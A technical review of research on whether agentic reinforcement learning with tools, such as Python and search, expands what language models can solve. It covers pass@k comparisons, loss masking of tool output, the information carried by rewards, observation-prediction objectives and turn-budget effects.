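A text-only model doesn't always have to guess. SHA-256, for example, is a public algorithm, so a model could in principle compute it in text, one operation at a time. For such cases, Lin and Xu give a second argument, based on length. They group solutions that use the same core algorithm into one strategy. A strategy is feasible for a model under a budget of B tokens if the model can write at least one of those solutions within B tokens, counting the prompt and all tool input and output.

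A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, because a loop has the same length however often it runs. A written account of the same checks needs at least one token per number. So for any token budget, there is a problem size at which the program fits and the written account doesn't. Lin and Xu conclude from this that tools strictly enlarge the set of feasible strategies.

One of their examples shows this at a realistic scale. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers (m, n), each at most 100, for which a certain polygon exists. The model turned the geometry into an equation and wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs. Writing out the tests would take 200,000 tokens even at 20 tokens per pair, but the experiments limited responses to 16,384 tokens.

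However, this second theorem is about strategies, and a problem can have more than one. Adding the numbers from 1 to ten million one by one is infeasible in text, but the formula n(n + 1) / 2 gives the sum in a line. So a text-only model that can't follow the program's strategy may still solve the problem with a different one.

Lin and Xu extend both arguments informally to search engines, external memory and interactive environments. For search, they point out that the chance that a model reproduces a passage without retrieving it shrinks exponentially with the amount of unpredictable information in the passage. But the answer to a question may contain much less information than the passage, so a model may be able to guess it without searching. For example, if a test asks for the nationality of each film's director and half the films have American directors, a model that always answers "American"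 is right half the time.

### Lin and Xu's experiments

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on 10,000 problems with eight attempts each. They then drew up to 256 attempts per problem from the trained model with Python and from the original Qwen3-8B without it. The benchmarks were two years of the AIME competition and Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard problems. The table gives pass@k in percent.

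| Benchmark | Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Trained, with Python | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.7 |
| | Untrained, text only | 63.3 | 83.1 | 90.0 |
| AIME25 | Trained, with Python | 68.4 | 91.2 | 96.7 |
| | Untrained, text only | 51.8 | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | Trained, with Python | 51.3 | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| | Untrained, text only | 35.9 | 55.7 | 68.4 |

The curves never cross, unlike those for text-only training in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and the differences at 256 attempts are just two problems in one year and three in the other. Omni-MATH-512 provides much better evidence. On that benchmark, the trained model with Python solved 15.4% of the problems (about 79) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on 1.8% (about 9) that the text-only model did solve.

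Python also helped on problems that don't call for heavy computation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem by how much a standard algorithm would help. On the lowest-rated problems, which depend mostly on mathematical insight, the model with Python still led by about 9% at 256 attempts. In some solutions, it used short programs to test a conjecture on examples before looking for a proof.

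### The right baseline for learning

The theorem compares a language model that has a tool with the same model without it, so training plays no part. It proves tool-supplied success, the first of the three senses of "new". In the experiments, the two models differ in both training and tools, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version of Qwen3-8B, but their pass@k comparison uses the untrained model.

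They describe tools as breaking the limit that support preservation places on text-only models, but more accurately, tools move that limit. By the cancellation above, a trained agent should be compared with the untrained agent that has the same tools, and the theorem gives no reason to think that training extends what that untrained agent can do.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) condenses the earlier calculation of a reweighted success rate into one formula, which shows how misleading the other baseline can be. A rate of R₀ becomes

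R₀ / (R₀ + (1 − R₀) × e^(−1/β))

Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts without tools and in 20% with them, in an environment without randomness. At β = 0.2, training raises the text-only rate to 13% and the tool-using rate to 97%. Training therefore raises the tool-using agent's success rate about fivefold, by reweighting alone. Someone who instead compares the trained agent with the untrained text-only model sees a rise from 0.1% to 97%, which includes the effect of adding tools, and might well conclude that training created a new ability.

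The text-only baseline can also make training look less effective than it was. Cheng and colleagues report BeyondAIME accuracy, in percent, for all four combinations:

| Qwen3 thinking model | Untrained, text only | Untrained, with Python | Trained, text only | Trained, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 54.3 | 50.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| 30B | 66.0 | 58.0 | 71.0 | 82.5 |

The 4B model gained 17 points over the untrained text-only model and 21 points over the untrained model with Python. Access to Python lowered accuracy by 4 points before training and raised it by almost 13 afterward, so most of its benefit appeared only after the model had learned to use it. However, these gains can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the training began with supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B.

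A fair test of learning therefore gives the untrained agent the same tools, turn limit, token budget and number of attempts as the trained one. Even then, the untrained agent may hardly use its tools, like the 30B thinking model that left its Python interpreter unused. Training that merely gets such a model to call Python could let it solve many more problems, but a better prompt might have done the same. Experimenters can check for this by giving the untrained agent clear instructions and a few examples of tool use before counting its failures.

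## How feedback from the environment reaches the model's weights

Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls in one episode. The tools return 25,000 tokens of search results, file contents and error messages, the agent writes another 10,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, and a grader scores the outcome 1 or 0. During the episode, the agent can use everything the tools returned. When the episode ends, the context disappears, and only the changes that training makes to the weights carry over to later episodes.

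### What the loss leaves out

After an episode, the training software runs the whole transcript through the model again and gets a probability for every token, including those that came from tools. It then computes a loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and developers have to choose which tokens count toward it. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Their objective contains an indicator I(t), which is 1 if the model wrote token t and 0 if the token came from a retrieved passage. Leaving aside the cap on step size, the update follows the gradient of

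Σ I(t) × A(t) × log π(token t | all earlier tokens) / Σ I(t)

where A(t) is the advantage. The same mask applies to the KL penalty. In the example, the sum covers the agent's 10,000 tokens and skips the other 25,000, so the model gets no practice in predicting a search result. *R1-Searcher* (2025) uses such a mask too, on the grounds that the model isn't supposed to generate the documents.

The mask is mathematically sound because the environment's part of a trajectory's probability doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the exact gradient of the expected reward contains no observation terms. Without the mask, the algorithm trains on a retrieved passage as if the model had written it. It makes the passage more likely after a successful attempt and less likely after a failed one, even if the passage was accurate and the agent misread it.

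This lowers the model's scores. With Qwen2.5-7B, Jin and colleagues got an average score of 0.431 on seven question-answering datasets with the mask and 0.343 without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025) found a smaller difference with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 36.1% with the mask and 34.5% without it. Neither comparison tests whether a model would benefit from learning to predict what its tools return. That requires a different loss that raises the probability of the returned passage whether or not the attempt succeeded.

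A masked observation still affects the update because it helps determine whether the attempt succeeds and is part of the context for every later action. If an agent opens the file named in an error message and then succeeds, training makes that action more likely after similar error messages. Training also changes the weights that process the error message, because the next action depends on them.

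Some retrieved content can also reach the weights through the agent's own words. An agent that reads that a director was born in Prague may repeat this in its reasoning, which the mask doesn't cover. *R-Search* (2025) deliberately trains on the evidence that the model writes from retrieved documents, while masking the documents themselves. However, an update raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. With the page in its context, a model might write "Prague" with probability 0.99, so the increase is only a hundredth of the maximum. Even that increase mostly reinforces copying from a page and does little to help the model recall the fact without one.

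### One bit per episode

A pass-or-fail reward carries little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in the verdict, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from a pass/fail outcome peaks at 1 bit, when the probability of success p is 50%. At p = 1%, it is only about 0.08 bits. A success would provide 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each of those expected failures provides only 0.014 bits.

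In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates how much information the largest models get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token of text provides up to 16 bits at the start, before the model has learned anything, and about 3 bits for most of the run. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, needed 12,000 to 23,000 tokens for a competition problem, so a verdict on its answer provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an episode contains a million output tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. These figures are rough because the leading companies rarely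 publish the length of their training episodes.

Tasks that the model almost always fails provide even less information. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, the verdict carries 0.00018 bits on average, while showing the model the one right answer would provide 16.6. The verdict never carries more information than the answer would, at any success rate, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. Training therefore gets very little information about behavior that the base model hardly ever produces, which supports the reweighting view without relying on any formula for the optimal policy.

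For agents, though, the one-bit limit applies to the reward but not to the whole update. In single-answer training, only the verdict comes from outside the model, but an agent's actions also depend on what its tools returned. If an agent copies an eight-digit order number from a file into a command, the command contains about 27 bits from the environment, and a successful attempt reinforces those digits. The update reinforces copied tokens only slightly, which keeps most of this information out of the weights, but some can still get in.

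The 25,000 tokens of tool output also contain less information than their number suggests, because many of them are predictable. In *ObsSpec*, Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained a small model of 0.6 billion parameters to guess terminal output while the real command was still running, and 66.4% of its guesses were exactly right. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a prediction error of 0.24 per token for Qwen3-14B on terminal output. If this figure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, it equals 0.35 bits, so 25,000 such tokens would contain about 8,700 bits. This is still thousands of times what the reward provides, though some of it, such as timestamps and process numbers, is unpredictable but not useful.

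### How much a few bits can change

Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, even though these figures suggest it should barely work. One explanation is that pretraining provides far more bits, but most of them are noise for any one task, such as the exact wording of a forum comment, while the reward concerns only the task that developers want the model to do. On this account, a strong base model is essential, because a few bits can adjust an existing skill but can't teach a language from nothing. This fits the fact that older game-playing agents needed enormous amounts of play to learn from scratch. It would also explain why developers add agent-like text late in pretraining, so that the model's first attempts sometimes succeed.

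A large change in behavior doesn't require much information if the model already produces the new behavior some of the time. If 1% of a model's answers are right, moving all of its probability onto those answers is a change of log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, in KL divergence. The pass/fail results of a hundred attempts at that success rate provide about 8 bits in total, although no real algorithm uses that information so efficiently.

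This explanation is speculative, however, and it understates how noisy the environment's feedback is. GRPO reinforces all 50 calls in a successful episode equally, so the useless ones average out only over many episodes. The explanation also relies on a sharper contrast with ordinary fine-tuning than there is, since GRPO's update is close to fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, sorted by reward.

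Ord warns against reading too much into the count of bits. The figures are upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the information available, and some information is worth much more than the rest. He guesses that the shortage of information reduces breadth, so that reinforcement learning can take a model very far on the tasks it trains on but brings fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere than pretraining did.

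The kind of information the weights have to store matters more than the total amount. The fact that a bug is on line 14 of a file is useful only in that repository, and the agent can look it up again. A habit such as opening the file named in an error message works in almost any repository. The base model was trained on plenty of text by programmers who do this, so reinforcement learning only needs to make the habit more frequent.

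Choices about when to act may need even less. An agent that has just read a search result can search again or answer, and in the question about the film director's nationality, this one choice decides between success and failure. Jin and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers. In the first 100 steps or so, their 7-billion-parameter model dropped filler words and its responses became much shorter. After that it began to search more often, and its rewards rose substantially. The reward never mentioned searching, and no retrieved passage counted toward the loss. (Whether so little information can also give an agent a goal is a separate question.)

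### Feedback with almost no content

Two experiments with mathematics problems come close to isolating the habit of using feedback, because the feedback itself contains almost no information. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in the usual way, with one answer per problem. They then let the model try again up to four times after a wrong answer. On nearly 70% of the problems it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Models that other groups had trained on single answers also repeated themselves more than they had before that training. The share of answers that were new within a conversation fell from 78% to 66% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 38% to 15% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

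In the next experiment, the 3B model trained on whole conversations. Each wrong answer led to a message such as "try again", and a correct answer ended the episode, earning less reward the more turns it took. The reported success rate within five turns was 52.3% for the starting model, 79.7% after single-answer training and 88.5% after training with retries. The message adds practically no information, because the episode continues only if the last answer was wrong. Even so, training and testing with the message gave a peak success rate more than 8% higher than with a blank prompt. The message seems to have prompted the model to try something different.

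Liu, Wang and colleagues' results on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, show how much a habit of trying different answers can raise scores without any new knowledge. With five attempts per question, the starting model scored 75.2%, the model with single-answer training on mathematics 66.8%, and the model that had practiced retrying 85.2%. They point out that a model that tries every option is guaranteed to succeed, so the rise is weak evidence of greater general knowledge.

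*Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) criticizes how the "try again" experiment compared models. That experiment tested the multi-turn model on successive attempts, with its earlier mistakes in context, and the single-turn model on independent attempts, without them, so some of the difference may come from the test. Liu, Song and colleagues trained the same 3B model on GSM8K with GRPO and tested every version both ways, with eight successive turns and with eight independent attempts. Training with feedback gave no clear advantage when the model was tested over eight turns, and it made the model worse at independent attempts. The loss was smaller when the reward for a correct answer decreased on later turns (1 for the first, 0.63 for the second, 0.5 for the third).

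Liu, Song and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. Eight independent attempts should then be nearly identical, so their Pass@8 is probably close to the success rate of a single attempt. The model with single-answer training scored about the same on both tests, which suggests that seven retries barely helped it, much like the models that kept repeating themselves. The model with multi-turn training began with worse answers and caught up by retrying. It may have learned to use its retries after all, but in a way that made its first answer worse.

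The conclusion is also limited to problems that state everything needed to solve them. By contrast, an agent that has to find which file contains a bug needs facts from its observations that it cannot get by reasoning alone.

### Training agents to predict what happens

Some recent methods put the observations back into the loss, this time as something to predict. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from recorded demonstrations by experts. At each point in a demonstration, the agent proposes several other actions, and the researchers run them and record what happens. If the task is to book a flight, one of these actions might enter an invalid date and produce an error message. The agent then trains on the loss

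−log p(next state | state, action)

which needs no reward. After that, it learns to imitate the experts' actions with the same weights. Across eight environments, the agents did better than agents that had only imitated experts, and in environments with checkable rewards they also made better starting points for reinforcement learning.

Shrivastava and colleagues combine prediction with reinforcement learning in a single step:

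loss = GRPO loss on the agent's tokens + 0.05 × prediction loss on terminal output

The model has already computed the probabilities of the terminal output, so the second term adds almost no computation. It also lets the model learn from failed attempts, which still show what each command did. In the training runs with Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded, and with GRPO alone the model could learn little from the rest.

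They trained three models on 8,770 terminal tasks, with and without the prediction term. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on 100 held-out tasks of the same kind and on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark.

| Starting model | Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Held-out tasks | 34.2 | 54.9 | 63.7 |
| | TerminalBench-2.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
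| Qwen3-14B | Held-out tasks | 35.3 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| | TerminalBench-2.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-8B after expert demonstrations | Held-out tasks | 38.5 | 63.5 | 73.1 |
| | TerminalBench-2.0 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Shrivastava and colleagues tested each model five times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench-2.0, for 445 attempts per model. The 8B model's successes nearly doubled, from 12 to 23, while the model that had been trained on expert demonstrations went from 34 to 35. The held-out tasks give firmer evidence of a benefit, since all three models improved on them by 5 to 10 points.

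They also measured how well the models predicted terminal output in transcripts from a stronger agent, Qwen3-32B. GRPO alone greatly improved task success but hardly changed the prediction error. This is the most direct evidence that masked training barely changes an agent's knowledge of its environment. With the prediction term, the 14B model's error fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on the held-out tasks, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 79% to 93%. On tasks from other sources, it fell only from 0.39 to 0.31, so much of what the model learned was probably specific to its training tasks. When the prediction term's weight was 0.2 instead of 0.05, some runs collapsed into episodes whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

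Other methods differ in what the model predicts. *TAPO* (2026) also trains one set of weights to act and to predict the next observation word for word. *EnvRL* adds the task of inferring which action led from one state to the next, and reports consistent gains. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards predictions that match the real outcome in meaning, and its model learned to leave out details such as item numbers. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that the next observation may have no bearing on the agent's next decision. In its method, the agent first writes down open questions whose answers could change its next action. This raised success rates by up to 6.3 points over ordinary observation prediction.

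### A placebo test

All these gains could come from the extra practice that an agent training on predictions gets in reading transcripts, reasoning about them and answering in the right format. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used placebo rewards to separate the effect of this practice from that of learning to predict. Che and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recorded moments from ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and had it reason about each action and predict the result. One version earned rewards for predictions that resembled the true next observation, and a second for predictions that resembled an observation from an unrelated moment. For a third, a coin flip decided every reward. They then tested all three versions on the household tasks, with and without a list of permitted actions.

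| Training | Prediction accuracy | pass@1, with list | pass@64, with list | pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 1.1 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 52.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 70.8 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 74.1 |

The model that learned false predictions did almost as well as the one that learned true ones. Training on true observations helped somewhat with single attempts when the agent had a list to choose from. Without the list, the agent trained on true observations solved the fewest tasks of the three agents. The ranking for pass@64 was the same in ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, but the differences were small. A second training method, in which the model learns from a version of itself that has seen the outcome, also kept most of its gains when the observations were mismatched.

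The coin-flip result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents improve by absorbing information from their environment. The reward contained no information about the environment or the quality of a response, yet the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts rose by 31 percentage points. The base model presumably had the necessary abilities already. Before training, 63% of its steps in ALFWorld produced no valid action, and about a quarter repeated an earlier cycle. After training, these figures fell to about 20% and 2%, and the model compared alternative actions more often before choosing. Coin flips don't favor any response, so the consistent direction of the change must come from another part of the training procedure. One candidate is the cap on step size, which affects likely and unlikely tokens differently.

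Predicting observations may still be useful despite this result. Che and colleagues tested models of only one size, mostly in simple text games where the base model often failed to produce a valid command, which is where a placebo could help most. Shrivastava and colleagues also compared their method with GRPO on real terminal tasks, so both versions had practice in acting and in the required format. But they did not report a version with mismatched terminal output, which would show how much of the additional gain depends on the terminal's actual output.

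## Whether trained agents solve tasks that untrained agents cannot

Zhai and colleagues tested whether training made new tasks solvable by giving trained and untrained agents the same tools and comparing their Pass@(k,T), which is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of interaction. They estimated it the same way as pass@k, with a separate set of attempts for each T.

Increasing the interaction budget T lets the agent get further within one attempt, while increasing k gives it more fresh starts. At T = 0, the agent has no tools and the measure is ordinary pass@k.

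### Why more attempts cannot replace a second search

In the earlier question about the nationality of a film's director, suppose an agent's first search finds the director's name half the time, and a second search for that name finds the nationality half the time. An attempt with two searches succeeds 25% of the time, and at least one of eight such attempts succeeds 90% of the time. With only one search per attempt, Pass@(k,1) is zero for every k, because each attempt starts with an empty context and can't use a name found in an earlier one.

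This assumes that the agent cannot guess. If it guesses the nationality correctly in 2% of one-search attempts, perhaps from the sound of the director's name, Pass@(64,1) is 73%.

### A search agent with 64 attempts per question

Zhai and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as their "untrained" agent, which had instruction tuning but no search training. They trained it on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Half were comparison questions, which need two independent lookups, and half were "bridge" questions like the one about the film. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the evidence, and each search returned the best-matching paragraph. GRPO ran for 1,000 steps with eight attempts per question, at most five searches per attempt, and a reward of 1 for an exact answer. They trained another copy of the model by supervised fine-tuning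 on one scripted demonstration for each of the same 200 questions.

They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new questions of each type and at 100 mathematics problems without a search tool. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once. The HotPotQA counts are for attempts with up to five searches.

| Problems | Untrained | Fine-tuned | GRPO | Gained by GRPO | Lost by GRPO |
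|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the untrained agent was slightly ahead with a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The two were about level at four attempts, and the trained agent led by 1.5 points at 16 attempts and 4 points at 64. Yue and colleagues had seen the reverse in mathematics, where the trained model led at first and the base model caught up. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarged the agent's capability boundary, the set of problems it can solve at least once, and that it did so on questions that require searching in sequence. (They also attribute the enlargement to a reweighting of strategies the base model already had, so they don't see the two ideas as opposed.)

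### Four more questions out of a hundred

The gain of four could be luck. If training had no effect, each of the six bridge questions whose outcome changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 1, in either direction, would then have a probability of 14/64, or about 0.22. The GRPO agent also solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned agent missed, while the fine-tuned agent solved one that the GRPO agent missed. The same calculation for that split gives 22/1,024, or about 0.02. The paper doesn't report these two probabilities, which are calculated here from its published counts.

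Zhai and colleagues report a bootstrap, a simulation that redraws each model's 64 attempts a thousand times using its observed success rate on each question. The 95% intervals are 2 to 8 for bridge questions gained and 1 to 5 for questions lost, so they overlap. The main doubt is whether an untrained agent that failed all 64 attempts at a question could still solve it with more attempts. The simulation can't address this because it gives that agent a success rate of exactly zero in every redraw. It also keeps the same questions and the same trained model, so it doesn't account for chance in which questions were chosen or how training turned out.

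The fine-tuned model was trained only on search demonstrations, yet it gained five mathematics problems and lost none. Zhai and colleagues treat the mathematics scores as a control and see no systematic ordering in them. But if the five-point gain in mathematics is noise, a four-point gain on bridge questions could be noise too.

The case for the claim is stronger if comparison questions are counted too. The trained agent gained five of these and lost one, the same split as on bridge questions, although Zhai and colleagues call the expansion on comparison questions "small" and the one on bridge questions "substantial". Together, the trained agent gained ten search questions and lost two, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But the result depends on when training stopped. At step 850, the trained agent solved 83 comparison questions and 78 bridge questions,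 one more of each than the untrained agent. In a second run, which added a bonus for retrieving unusual sets of paragraphs and broke off early, the trained agent gained four bridge questions and lost three.

Even a real difference in counts would not show that the untrained agent *cannot* solve the questions that only the trained agent solved. By the earlier calculation, 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6%. Suppose both agents would solve a question in 1% of their attempts. Each then has a 47% chance of solving it within 64 attempts, and there is a one-in-four chance that only the trained agent solves it, which would count as an expansion.

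The widening gap doesn't establish that trained agents solve tasks that untrained agents cannot, either. Zhai and colleagues argue that if training only improved efficiency, its advantage would be largest with one attempt and shrink with more. But suppose an untrained agent solves one question in 60% of attempts and another in 0.5%, and training changes the rates to 55% and 3%. Average success on one attempt falls from about 30% to 29%, while the average chance of solving a question at least once in 64 attempts rises from about 64% to 93%. The resulting curves have the same shape as the published ones, even though the untrained agent could already solve both questions.

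### Does the gain depend on a second search?

Zhai and colleagues ran separate sets of attempts for each search limit, which makes it possible to check whether training helps most when the agent can search in sequence. These are the numbers of bridge questions solved within 64 attempts:

| Searches allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3 | 67 | 76 | 76 | 77 |
| Fine-tuned | 20 | 54 | 72 | 75 | 73 |
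| GRPO | 9 | 71 | 80 | 78 | 81 |

With one search, the untrained agent solved 67 questions that supposedly need two. Its success rate on a single attempt was 30.7% with one search and 36.3% with five, so it didn't need many lucky guesses. The small collection of paragraphs probably helped. Each search covers only ten paragraphs, so a query built from the question's words may directly retrieve the one with the answer, and the model may remember the fact that connects the question to it.

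The GRPO agent led the untrained agent by six questions with no search, four with one search, four with two, two with three and four with five. If the lead came from having learned to chain searches together, it should have appeared only when the agent had at least two. Some of the gain may come from something simpler, such as being more willing to give a short answer in the form that the checker accepts. On comparison questions without any search, the untrained agent solved 6 and the GRPO agent solved 24.

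The comparison with fine-tuning has a similar problem. Zhai and colleagues attribute the 9-to-1 split to the learning signal, self-directed exploration rather than imitation, because both models trained on the same 200 questions. But GRPO also trained for much longer, generating 16,000 attempts over about 55 hours, while fine-tuning made three passes over 200 scripted demonstrations in about 12 minutes. The result supports GRPO over these particular demonstrations, and richer or more varied ones might have done better.

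The experiments also don't show that interaction explains the difference between search and mathematics. Zhai and colleagues left mathematics out of training, so we can conclude only that practice at searching didn't carry over to it, since the score stayed at 84. A controlled comparison would train the same model with GRPO on 200 single-answer mathematics problems and count gains and losses in the same way. Zhai and colleagues list other limits, including their use of one 7B model, one tool and ten-paragraph collections.

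### More tasks and longer episodes

Zhu and colleagues provide much broader evidence. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four kinds of task:

- FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes (up to 70 turns)
- DeepCoder-MT, in which it submits a program, sees the results of unit tests and revises (10 turns)
- BFCL, a test of multi-step tool calling (24 turns)
- InterCode-SQL, in which it queries a database (10 turns)

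Besides GRPO, the experiments used PPO, which trains a second model to estimate how promising each situation is, and GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. The trained agents stayed ahead of the untrained ones as the number of attempts rose to 128. The same happened with two models from other families and on Terminal-Bench, a set of more realistic command-line tasks. Because the lead recurred across so many settings, it is very unlikely to be a fluke of a single training run or a particular set of one hundred questions.

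The trained agent's lead is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues plot average success rates, which don't show how many tasks one agent solved and the other didn't. A task with no success in 128 attempts could still have a true success rate of 2.3%. Their sampling settings may also keep the untrained agent from solving some tasks. At every token, they sampled only from the most likely options that together make up 90% of the probability (a "top-p" of 0.9). An action that needs a token outside that group never appears, however many attempts the agent gets. If training raises such a token's probability from 5% to 20%, the action goes from never appearing to appearing often, even though training only made an already possible token more likely.

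The turn limit matters even more. Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of attempts at eight and cut the interaction budget to three quarters, a half and a quarter of the maximum, telling the agent how many turns it had left. The table gives pass@8 in percent at a quarter of the budget and at the full budget. "Mixed budgets" refers to BudgetMix, their remedy.

| Task | Model | Untrained, quarter | GRPO, quarter | Mixed budgets, quarter | Untrained, full | GRPO, full | Mixed budgets, full |
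|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 4B | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| | 8B | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 4B | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| | 8B | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| BFCL | 4B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| | 8B | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 4B | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
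| | 8B | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

With the full budget, GRPO training raised success on all four tasks at both model sizes, by 4 to 20 points. With a quarter of the budget, the GRPO agents matched the untrained agent in one of the eight cases and did worse in the other seven. The largest drop was for the 8B model on DeepCoder-MT, from 42.8% to 31.5%.

Some tasks are impossible in so few turns, because a FrozenLake map may need a longer path or a BFCL task may need more tool calls. Zhu and colleagues calculated the limits this places on performance, and both agents were well below them. The programming and database tasks have no such limit, since a perfect first submission would succeed in one turn. Agents trained with the other algorithms, PPO and GiGPO, kept a lead over the untrained agents on FrozenLake at a quarter of the budget (only a slight one for GiGPO at 8B), but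 all of them fell behind on DeepCoder-MT.

So whether training expands or shrinks what an agent can do may depend on the experimenter's turn limit. The film question therefore gives the argument for interaction only limited support, because it shows that some tasks need a minimum number of turns, which applies equally to trained and untrained agents. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the trained agents made better use of turns beyond that minimum. Between three quarters of the turn budget and the full budget, the untrained 4B agent's success rate on the database task rose from 31.8% to 33.5%, while the GRPO agent's rose from 37.4% to 46.0%. Zhu and colleagues connect this to better recovery from errors.

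More turns can hurt an untrained agent. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, the untrained agent succeeded on 31.6% of attempts at comparison questions when allowed two searches, but on 18.6% when allowed five. They prove that Pass@(k,T) never falls as the turn limit T grows, but the proof assumes that the agent behaves identically under both limits until the shorter one runs out. The agent evidently violated that assumption, since a drop this large over 6,400 attempts can't be sampling noise. The GRPO agent succeeded on 29.9% of attempts with two searches and 27.8% with five. It went from slightly behind the untrained agent to far ahead of it, mostly because the untrained agent got worse.

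### Training with mixed budgets

Ordinary training gives the agent the full budget every time, so a solution that took nine submissions earns the same reward as one that took two. BudgetMix keeps the same reward but varies the budget. For each task in a batch, it picks a budget at random from ten values between 10% and 100% of the maximum and states it in the prompt. All attempts at the task share that budget, and an attempt that runs out of turns without succeeding earns nothing. The agent can't rely on retries under a small budget, so GRPO reinforces attempts whose early actions were good.

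Averaged over tasks, sizes and algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by 7.5 points at a quarter of the budget, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three quarters and about 1 at the full budget. With BudgetMix, the GRPO agents also beat the untrained ones in all eight quarter-budget comparisons in the table. The earlier reversals therefore came from how the agents had practiced, not from an inherent drawback of agentic reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues present the method as a preliminary remedy. It matters most where a wrong action can't be undone, as with payments or database changes, because an agent that succeeds through retries is poorly suited to such tasks.

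### Checking the newly solved problems again

*KARL* (2026) argues for expansion using a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, trained to search document collections over as many as 200 steps. On one benchmark, the trained agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the untrained agent's best in 16. Of the training questions that the untrained agent had never solved in 16 attempts, 37.2% became at least partly solvable after training, even though the training run had left those questions out. The paper presents this as direct evidence of new capabilities.

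Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the untrained agent cannot solve a question, since an agent that fails all 16 could still have a success rate of 17%. Selecting the questions it failed also biases the comparison, because it was merely unlucky on some of them. The comparison lacks a control in which the untrained agent attempts these questions a second time. If its true success rate were 3% on each question, another 16 attempts would solve about 39% of them without any training.

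*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports a check of this kind for mathematics and physics problems. The researchers took 121 problems that only the trained model had solved and gave the base model 56 more samples for each. It solved 87 of them, or 72%. These were not agent tasks, but the same check would work on agent tasks. Zhai and colleagues could repeat it on their five bridge questions with little compute. If the untrained agent's true success rate on one of them is 1%, another 256 attempts would have a 92% chance of finding a solution.

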